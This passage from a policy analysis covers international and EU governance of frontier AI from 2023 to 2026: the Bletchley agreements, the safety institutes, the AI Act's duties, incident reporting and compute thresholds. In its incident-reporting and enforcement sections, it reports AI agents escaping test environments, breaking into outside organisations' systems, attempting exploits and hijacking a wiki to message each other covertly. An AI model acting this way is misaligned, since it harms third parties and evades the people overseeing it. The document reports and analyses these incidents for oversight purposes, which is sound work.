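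They then agreed to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, and to each develop risk-based policies, with suitable tests and more openness from companies. They accepted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording serves the same purpose as the Hiroshima code's clause on jurisdictions, and it let China keep its filing system and Britain its white paper.

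The declaration is soft law. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, but no government promised to pass a law or meet a deadline. The declaration matters mainly because China and the United States both endorsed its statement that advanced AI might escape human control. Four months later, the Chinese standards committee TC260 added its clause on AI that can deceive people or copy itself, though there is no direct evidence that Bletchley prompted this.

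### The narrower understanding on testing

A smaller group met on 2 November to discuss government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, records the outcome. The governments taking part were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

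China was not among them, and neither were 17 other countries that had endorsed the declaration the day before. Sunak described the governments as "like-minded", according to NDTV's *At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks*. Some news coverage conflated the two agreements. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), for example, attributed the testing agreement to 27 governments.

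| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Testing understanding, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | Ten countries and the EU |
| China | Yes | No |
| Companies | None | Ten, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately |
| Subject | Risks of frontier AI and cooperation in research and policy | Tests of the next generation of models before and after release |
| Legal force | None | None |

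The governments in the smaller group accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models "developed within their countries". The tests would focus on dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model would be available, and to work towards common methods and, eventually, common standards. The companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models.

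This arrangement gave the main role to a developer's home government, so most of the work would fall to the United States, where most of the companies had their headquarters. Australia, for instance, would depend largely on American or British results for the models its citizens used, although the statement left it free to protect them in other ways. A frontier model from Alibaba or Baidu would be outside the arrangement. In China, it would face the review required for public chatbots, but that review had no specific test for help with weapons.

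The group did not specify which models counted as the next generation, how long before release the tests should happen, or what result would be unacceptable. Biden's order at least set a compute threshold that determined which developers had to report.

### The British and American safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit. Each government renamed its institute in 2025, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute.

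The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and kept its chair and its research team. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives it three functions: testing advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

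Its first tests were likely to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or disinformation;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- how well a system's safeguards and security withstand attack;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The government had two good arguments for testing AI models itself. First, outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. Second, some tests require secret knowledge that only governments have. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a weapon would work, a tester has to know how such weapons are made.

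But the institute was "not a regulator", in the government's words, and had no legal right to see a model. It depended on access to frontier systems, which the leading companies had promised to the taskforce as a priority, and the government hoped they would extend this promise to the institute. If a developer gave the researchers access and they found that its new model gave useful help with a pathogen, they could tell the company and warn ministers, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. If a developer refused access, the researchers might have to wait until the model was on public sale.

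The institute would not declare any model safe, since its tests might miss a dangerous ability. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would publish only selected results and would keep its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests. Keeping the methods confidential is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

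The American institute was part of NIST, the measurement agency, and focused more on standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places for researchers to test new systems. It would also support the department's work under Biden's order and cooperate with the British institute.

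NIST took a cooperative approach. On 2 November, NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium, with letters of interest due by 2 December. Members would sign research agreements and contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. The institute would also support use of NIST's voluntary risk framework, but it could not compel a company to hand over a model. Biden's order let the Commerce Department demand a developer's red-team results, though the government would still be relying on the developer's own testing.

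### A shared report on the science

The countries at Bletchley also supported a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the academics who would write it. The participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel, and the British institute would provide the secretariat.

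The report would summarise existing research without recommending policy. Sunak had in mind something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to Courthouse News. The report could not compel companies to act, but it gave the declaration's promise of shared understanding a concrete form. It was also open to China, unlike the testing plan.

### Criticism and the organisers' answers

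Critics thought the largest companies had too much influence over the summit. The companies' chief executives had urged Sunak to hold one, and ten companies took part in the session on testing. Axios reported that only three people represented civil society at the summit table, and executives of medium-sized technology companies complained that they had no way to take part. One of the three, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, welcomed testing before release but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

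The organisers could point to events with a wider range of people before the summit, hosted by bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Sunak also presented government testing as a check on the companies. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), he said that the world should not rely on them "to mark their own homework". Government testing is a reasonable reply to the charge that the companies had written the agenda to suit themselves, but it does not remove their influence, because the new government testing body could see a model only if its developer agreed.

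A second complaint was that talk of catastrophe distracted from harm AI was already doing. Civil society groups at the summit asked governments to give priority to established harms to people's rights and daily lives, and trade unions argued similarly in an open letter. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on the first day, also called for action on present threats such as discrimination. Věra Jourová of the European Commission called the choice between present and future harms "a false debate" because transparency and public oversight introduced now would help with both.

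The British organisers agreed with her, at least in writing. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness, and the chair's summary records a view that governments should tackle current harms as energetically as frontier risks. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists bias and misinformation among the subjects for testing. Yet the declaration's agenda for action covers only frontier risk. Britain's main response to present harms was still the white paper, which gave a rejected job applicant no new rights. The critics were right about that imbalance, even if the summit did not cause it.

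The third criticism was that nothing agreed at Bletchley was binding. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the British government's closing press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Dana Rao, an executive at Adobe, told Axios (2023) that agreeing on the importance of safety was easy and "everything else is hard". Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for the opposition Labour Party, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" and called for binding requirements. Labour won the 2024 election and promised legislation.

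Some participants had also wanted more. According to the chair's summary, several expected voluntary commitments to need a legal basis eventually. Others suggested that governments might treat some models as dangerous until developers proved them safe, test models early in training, or limit how often a system could fail. The summit left these ideas to later meetings.

Sunak had given his answer in a speech on 26 October, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, in which he asked how ministers could write sensible laws about something "we don't yet fully understand". This is a good argument against putting detailed pass marks into a statute in 2023, when even specialists disagreed about how to test for dangerous abilities. It is a much weaker argument for leaving the institute without a right of access, because the government meant to gain that understanding through testing.

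## The EU AI Act as the binding alternative, 2023 to 2026

The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI. In 2023, while other governments were writing codes and an executive order, EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models themselves. The Act became law in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the companies that develop these models.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

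In December 2022 the member governments had left the detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later act, but the European Parliament wanted them in the statute. Its position, adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, proposed duties for every provider of a "foundation model". Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, check the quality of their training data, document the model for businesses that built on it, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The duties did not depend on size, so a small laboratory would have had the same duties for its model as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

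In November, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing statutory duties for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a model card, a short description of what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply a model, so the law should regulate applications. Britain had made much the same argument in its white paper.

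They also had industries to protect. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* names France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha among the few European start-ups trying to compete with the American developers. But smaller European companies that build on other people's models had the opposite interest, because a law that regulated only applications would make them answer for models they had not trained. Civil society groups quoted by Brookings wanted to spare small providers and users duties "better suited to original developers".

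In the compromise of 8 December, Parliament got binding duties for all general-purpose models, and the governments that feared for their start-ups got a short list of duties for most models, with heavier ones reserved for the most powerful. The Act also kept the codes that the three governments had wanted in place of legal duties, but as one way for a company to show that it has met those duties.

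### What every provider owes

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted guidelines on the scope of these duties on 18 July 2025. Under the guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, would be just above that threshold.

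The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties of every provider. Providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the content used for training, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

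### The 10^25 presumption and how to contest it

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as major accidents or widespread damage to public health or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its number of users and degree of autonomy.

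The European Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation, but it was still 10^25 in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The Commission's December 2024 set of answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), put the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies were developing such models.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation this takes

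6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

The developer knows from its own plan that the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The notice can therefore be due long before release, even before the training run starts.

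The developer may contest the classification in the same notice. It has to show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks despite the compute used to train it. If a training run went badly, for example, the developer might submit test results showing that the model is far less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

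This procedure corrects some of the crudeness of a compute threshold, but it works less well for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Developers have every reason to contest an overclassification but little reason to volunteer that an efficient model just under 10^25 is dangerous. To identify such models, the Commission depends on its own monitoring and on alerts from its scientific panel of independent experts, appointed in June 2026.

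Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the model, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code cover similar subjects, but in the EU a provider that neglects these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

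### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and public bodies, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the much longer safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

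A company that signs the safety chapter commits to a set procedure before it releases a model:

- identify the risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- work out scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm;
- test the model against them, normally with independent outside evaluators as well;
- compare the results with measurable limits that the company set in advance;
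- release the model only if every risk is within its limit.

The last two steps have no counterpart in the Hiroshima code. But the company chooses its own limits, and they can be lenient as long as it sets them beforehand and can defend them to the regulator.

The company describes the general procedure in a Safety and Security Framework, applies it to each model in a Model Report, and gives both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The framework must also make clear who in the company is responsible. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. A company has to publish summaries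 of its framework and Model Reports only in limited circumstances.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55(2), reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is available. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signing therefore saves a company from devising its own method and persuading the Commission that it is adequate. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only the standard creates a legal presumption that the company complies.

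Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed when the first list came out in August 2025. All of these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

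### One duty from statute to company practice

Each layer of the rules adds detail on incident reporting, though questions remain open. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Elsewhere the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

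The Code replaces "undue delay" with a number of days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

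The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has also issued a template for the reports and, as act legal notes, clarified that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office under these rules. It did not report another case from May, in which, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems and tried to exploit a security flaw. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported the case (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said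 that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote that the company had not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, so it is unclear how long after the takeover OpenAI filed it.

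Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and the law leaves room for that reading. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A definition based on results suits AI agents less well than chemical plants, where an explosion is hard to miss. An agent that escapes and happens to do no damage may reveal just as much about a developer's controls as one that does.

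The last layer is the company's own procedure. On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment, its term for cases where models take unexpected actions, and disclosed further examples. A regulator can compare such a document with the deadlines in the Code, but it can't easily find incidents that staff never recorded. Outsiders, not OpenAI, brought the RubyGems case to light.

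### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained formal power to enforce them against model developers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the AI Office may now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The British safety institute had none of these powers in 2023.

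The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use formal powers if those fail. It has few staff for this work. In July The Next Web counted 36 people in the enforcement unit, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 to the office. It had also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may prove as useful as the extra staff if companies under-report.

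The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A year after the duty to publish a summary of training data began, many developers had published only a sketchy one or none. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then be fined for not answering.

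OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because of events that summer. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

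On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had announced no investigation and imposed no fine.

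### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt this because both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. On this reading, a model that breaks into another company's servers during pre-market testing falls under computer crime law, and the AI Office has no rule to enforce.

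Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The statute offers some support for this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and Article 52 can require notification before training has finished. Both provisions would lose much of their purpose if the law covered models only after release.

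Much probably depends on which model was involved. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, the exemption hardly applies, since the model had reached the market. If nobody outside the company had used the model, the lawyers' argument is fairly strong, and a court would have to decide whether the specific words about development outweigh the general exemption. Imposing a fine would also be difficult because the incidents took place before the provisions on fines began to apply on 2 August.

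If the exemption prevails, the EU will have much the same gap as China's Interim Measures, which do not cover models used only internally. The gap matters more in 2026 than it did when the negotiators settled the text, since they mainly expected harm from models that customers use.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which made up most of the 2021 draft, are further behind. They rely on harmonised standards to define what counts as adequate accuracy or human oversight, for example, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC did not finish these standards in time. In October 2025 the two bodies announced exceptional measures to speed up the work (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*). In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules, and the resulting amendment, the AI Omnibus, became part of the Act in July 2026.

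| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2026 | December 2027 |
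| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Software that ranks job applicants, a standard example of high-risk AI since 2021, will thus be subject to no specific requirements under these rules until more than six years after the Commission proposed them. The rules on general-purpose models were added to the Act late but took effect earlier, partly because the experts needed about a year to write a code, while standards committees had to agree on technical requirements for many different products.

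### Whether the Act sets standards worldwide

EU officials have long hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because the market is too large to leave, and other governments then copy the rules. The usual precedent is the EU's data protection law. A 2024 Brookings publication, co-written by an AI Office official, said the AI Act could have a similar influence but that it was too early to tell.

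Companies have moved partly in that direction. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to Brussels. Developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so a risk assessment written for the AI Office also covers the model used in Brazil or Japan. But developers give the AI Office the details in confidence, so other governments have little to use.

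Most other governments have declined to follow the EU. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, and China had written its rule before the EU finished negotiating the AI Act. California adopted a reporting duty for frontier developers that September, outside any federal scheme. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies. South Korea came closest to the European model. Its statute, which has applied since January 2026, includes special duties for high-impact uses, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

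## The five approaches compared at the end of 2023

On 31 December 2023, only China had rules in force that a company had to satisfy before offering a new chatbot to the public. Biden's order was two months old, and the Commerce Department had another four weeks to start demanding reports from developers. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, but neither the Parliament nor the Council had adopted it. The British and G7 texts created no new legal duties for companies. The table shows the rules EU negotiators agreed on as if they already applied.

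| | United States | United Kingdom | China | G7 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | Company commitments; Executive Order 14110 | White paper; Bletchley texts | Interim Measures, plus two older sets of rules | Hiroshima code | AI Act |
| Legal force | Commitments voluntary; order binding through older statutes | No new law | Binding ministry rules | None | Binding statute |
| What triggers a duty | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | A use that existing law covers | A service open to the public in mainland China | Nothing; developers judge whether their systems are "most advanced" | Sale of a general-purpose model, with more duties above 10^25 operations; otherwise the intended use |
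| Who is bound | Developers and cluster owners | Businesses, under existing law | Providers of the service | Nobody | Providers of models; providers and users of high-risk systems |
| Risks named | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, bias | Cyberattack, biotechnology, loss of control, unfairness | Banned political content, discrimination, falsehood, breaches of rights | Weapons, cyberattack, self-copying, bias, threats to democracy | Large-scale harm to safety, health and rights |
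| Testing | Companies report the results of their tests | Voluntary, with a government institute | Security assessment, with pass rates in draft | Recommended, inside and outside the company | Required above 10^25 operations |
| Disclosure to government | Training plans, security, weights, test results | Voluntary access to models | Assessment and algorithm filing; data on inspection | Encouraged, with no recipient named | Notice of large models, documentation, serious incidents |
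| Disclosure to the public | Promised reports on major models | Safety policies, on request | Labels on images and video | Transparency reports | Summary of training data |
| Penalty | None in the order itself; older statutes may supply one | Only under existing law | Suspension, and fines under other statutes | None | For model providers, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| How it comes undone | A president's signature | A change of policy | The ministries rewrite it | Developers ignore it | Parliament and Council amend it |

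The approaches differ most in the rows on triggers and penalties. The American order's requirements depended on how a developer trained a model, China's on who could use it, and Britain's on what people used it for. The EU's combined size, sale and use. These differences matter most when a developer builds a powerful model but doesn't immediately sell it.

### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a language model with a trillion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, this takes

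6 × 10^12 × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations,

which is half the American threshold and five times the European one. The company does business in all five jurisdictions. For six months, only its own engineers use the model, to write software. Then it opens the model to the public as a chatbot.

Biden's order requires no report about the model while it stays inside the company, but the company might still have to tell the Commerce Department about its computers. It would have to report any cluster above the order's threshold. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would finish the training in about 14 days. With a cluster a fifth as fast, the training would take about 72 days and the company would have nothing to report.

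In the EU, a company that plans to sell the model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 operations, so the notice may be due before training begins. Lawyers were still disputing in 2026 how many of the other duties apply before release. China's Interim Measures do not apply at this stage. British data protection law covers any personal data in the training set, but no British rule addresses the model's capabilities. Under the Hiroshima code, the company should already be testing the model and protecting its weights, if it accepts that the model is among the most advanced.

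Suppose that in the third month a tester finds that the model gives a novice real help with a pathogen. None of the American, British or Chinese instruments obliges the company to tell the government or stop using the model. Under the Hiroshima code, the company should reduce the risk. If it signed the White House commitments, it also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities. Neither sets a penalty. The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would be the only binding one, if it applies to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

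The public launch makes the greatest difference in China. The company must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which in practice means waiting for approval, and it becomes legally responsible for the chatbot's output. Yet the chatbot could pass TC260's draft tests despite its flaw, because none of the 31 risks specifically covers help with making weapons. In the EU, the launch removes any doubt that the company must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A company that ignored the tester's finding could face a fine.

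In the United States, the launch does not trigger the order's reporting rules, but a signatory of the July commitments should publish a report on the model's capabilities and limitations. The Hiroshima code calls for a similar report. Britain's new institute could test the chatbot if the company gave it access, and existing regulators could act if someone used the chatbot illegally, for example to screen job applicants unfairly.

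If the same company used 2 × 10^26 operations instead, only the American requirements would change. China's rules, for example, would apply equally to a chatbot a thousand times smaller. Under the American order, the company would have to report its training plans, its security, who held the weights and the results of its red-team tests, even if it never released the model. The Commerce Department would then learn about the pathogen, but the order would not let it block the launch.

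### Compute as a trigger

Only one government's response thus changes when compute increases fourfold, and it changes completely. That change makes sense only if compute is a good predictor of which models are dangerous.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter, provided that regulators update the thresholds, use other measures alongside them and choose each model's safeguards based on further tests. The EU's design is closer to this advice than the American one was, because a developer whose model crosses the European threshold must test it and reduce its risks as well as report it.

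Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that compute is roughly known in advance, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that the figures are comparable across companies. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, took 90–99% of all training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a more capable model.

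That relationship has weakened because developers now gain so much from work done after pre-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had further training in step-by-step reasoning and more computing time for each answer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but this is a guess because OpenAI had not published the figures. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, add a tenth for reasoning training and stay below the American threshold with a total of 9.9 × 10^25, even though the added training might transform what the model can do.

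Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need only 6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger than DistilBERT, but the accounting problem is the same. The problem is less serious when the developer has already reported the teacher.

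The EU's compute threshold includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the threshold in Biden's order did not. Synthetic data made up about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. A model with the same share and a total of 1.2 × 10^26 by the European method would have a total of 0.9 × 10^26 by the American one, so it would exceed the order's threshold only if its compute were counted the European way.

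Even a perfect count of training operations would not capture capabilities added after training. A coding assistant with access to files, a web browser and more time for each task can do much more than the model alone. Epoch AI wrote this analysis with policy staff at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has an obvious interest in how governments set these thresholds, but that does not invalidate its technical points. The article suggests better measurements, more testing, and rules for particular applications or whole companies, without asking governments to abandon compute.

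In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's further remark that many used "considerably less" and says that the count includes later stages of training. Most of Anthropic's new models would therefore have fallen below the threshold that Biden set in 2023 to catch future models.

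This is strong evidence against using 10^26 as the only trigger, but it doesn't show that the largest models stayed below it. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's most powerful models to have used more, and guesses that they did. The evidence also has little bearing on the EU's threshold, because a model well below 10^26 can still be above 10^25. The larger worry for backslashN is international agreements that depend on monitoring big computing clusters, because a secret project is easier to hide if a frontier model needs less compute.

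*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about a different measure, pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better algorithm lowers a model's loss even when the compute stays the same, so loss would reflect some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. But reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, does not affect pre-training loss. Kaplan lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

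A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Separate projections by Epoch AI also imply that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would reduce the paperwork but exempt more of the models that use compute efficiently.

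No single compute threshold solves both problems. Compute was a reasonable first filter in 2023, when the largest training runs mostly produced the most capable models and governments had no agreed test of capability. The weaknesses of a compute threshold affected the American order more than the EU's rules, which also let the Commission designate models trained with less compute. California kept the American order's threshold of 10^26 operations in its later law on frontier developers, but a state department must review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

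### Studies that compared the texts

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) compares five early attempts at regulation: the EU's AI Act, Biden's order, China's Interim Measures, and bills from Canada and Brazil. The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, then coded each text on 11 features, including whether the law has passed, whom it covers, how officials enforce it, what sanctions they can impose, and whether it acts before or after harm occurs. They left out the British white paper and the Hiroshima process because neither is binding. They argue that calling such documents "regulation" gives the public a false sense of safety.

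The study groups the United States and China as regulators of technology because both wrote rules for a type of model or system. The EU, Canada and Brazil began by regulating uses of AI and added general-purpose models later. The study also finds that all five combine prevention with remedies after the fact, and that voluntary principles usually came before binding rules. Enforcement differs among them, and is highly centralised around one internet regulator in China but spread across many agencies in the United States.

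These categories help sort laws but can hide differences that matter to a developer. The American order and the Chinese measures are both "technology-focused", yet in the worked example they applied to the same stage of the same model only once it reached 2 × 10^26 operations. The study also describes the order as mandating safety tests before deployment, which is stronger than the order's interim wording about tests a company had already conducted. Two of the five texts were only bills. Canada's stalled before the 2025 election, and Brazil's had passed only the Senate when the study was written.

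Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the United States and China in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other bodies. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two authors then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" that there were important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphasis.

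| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
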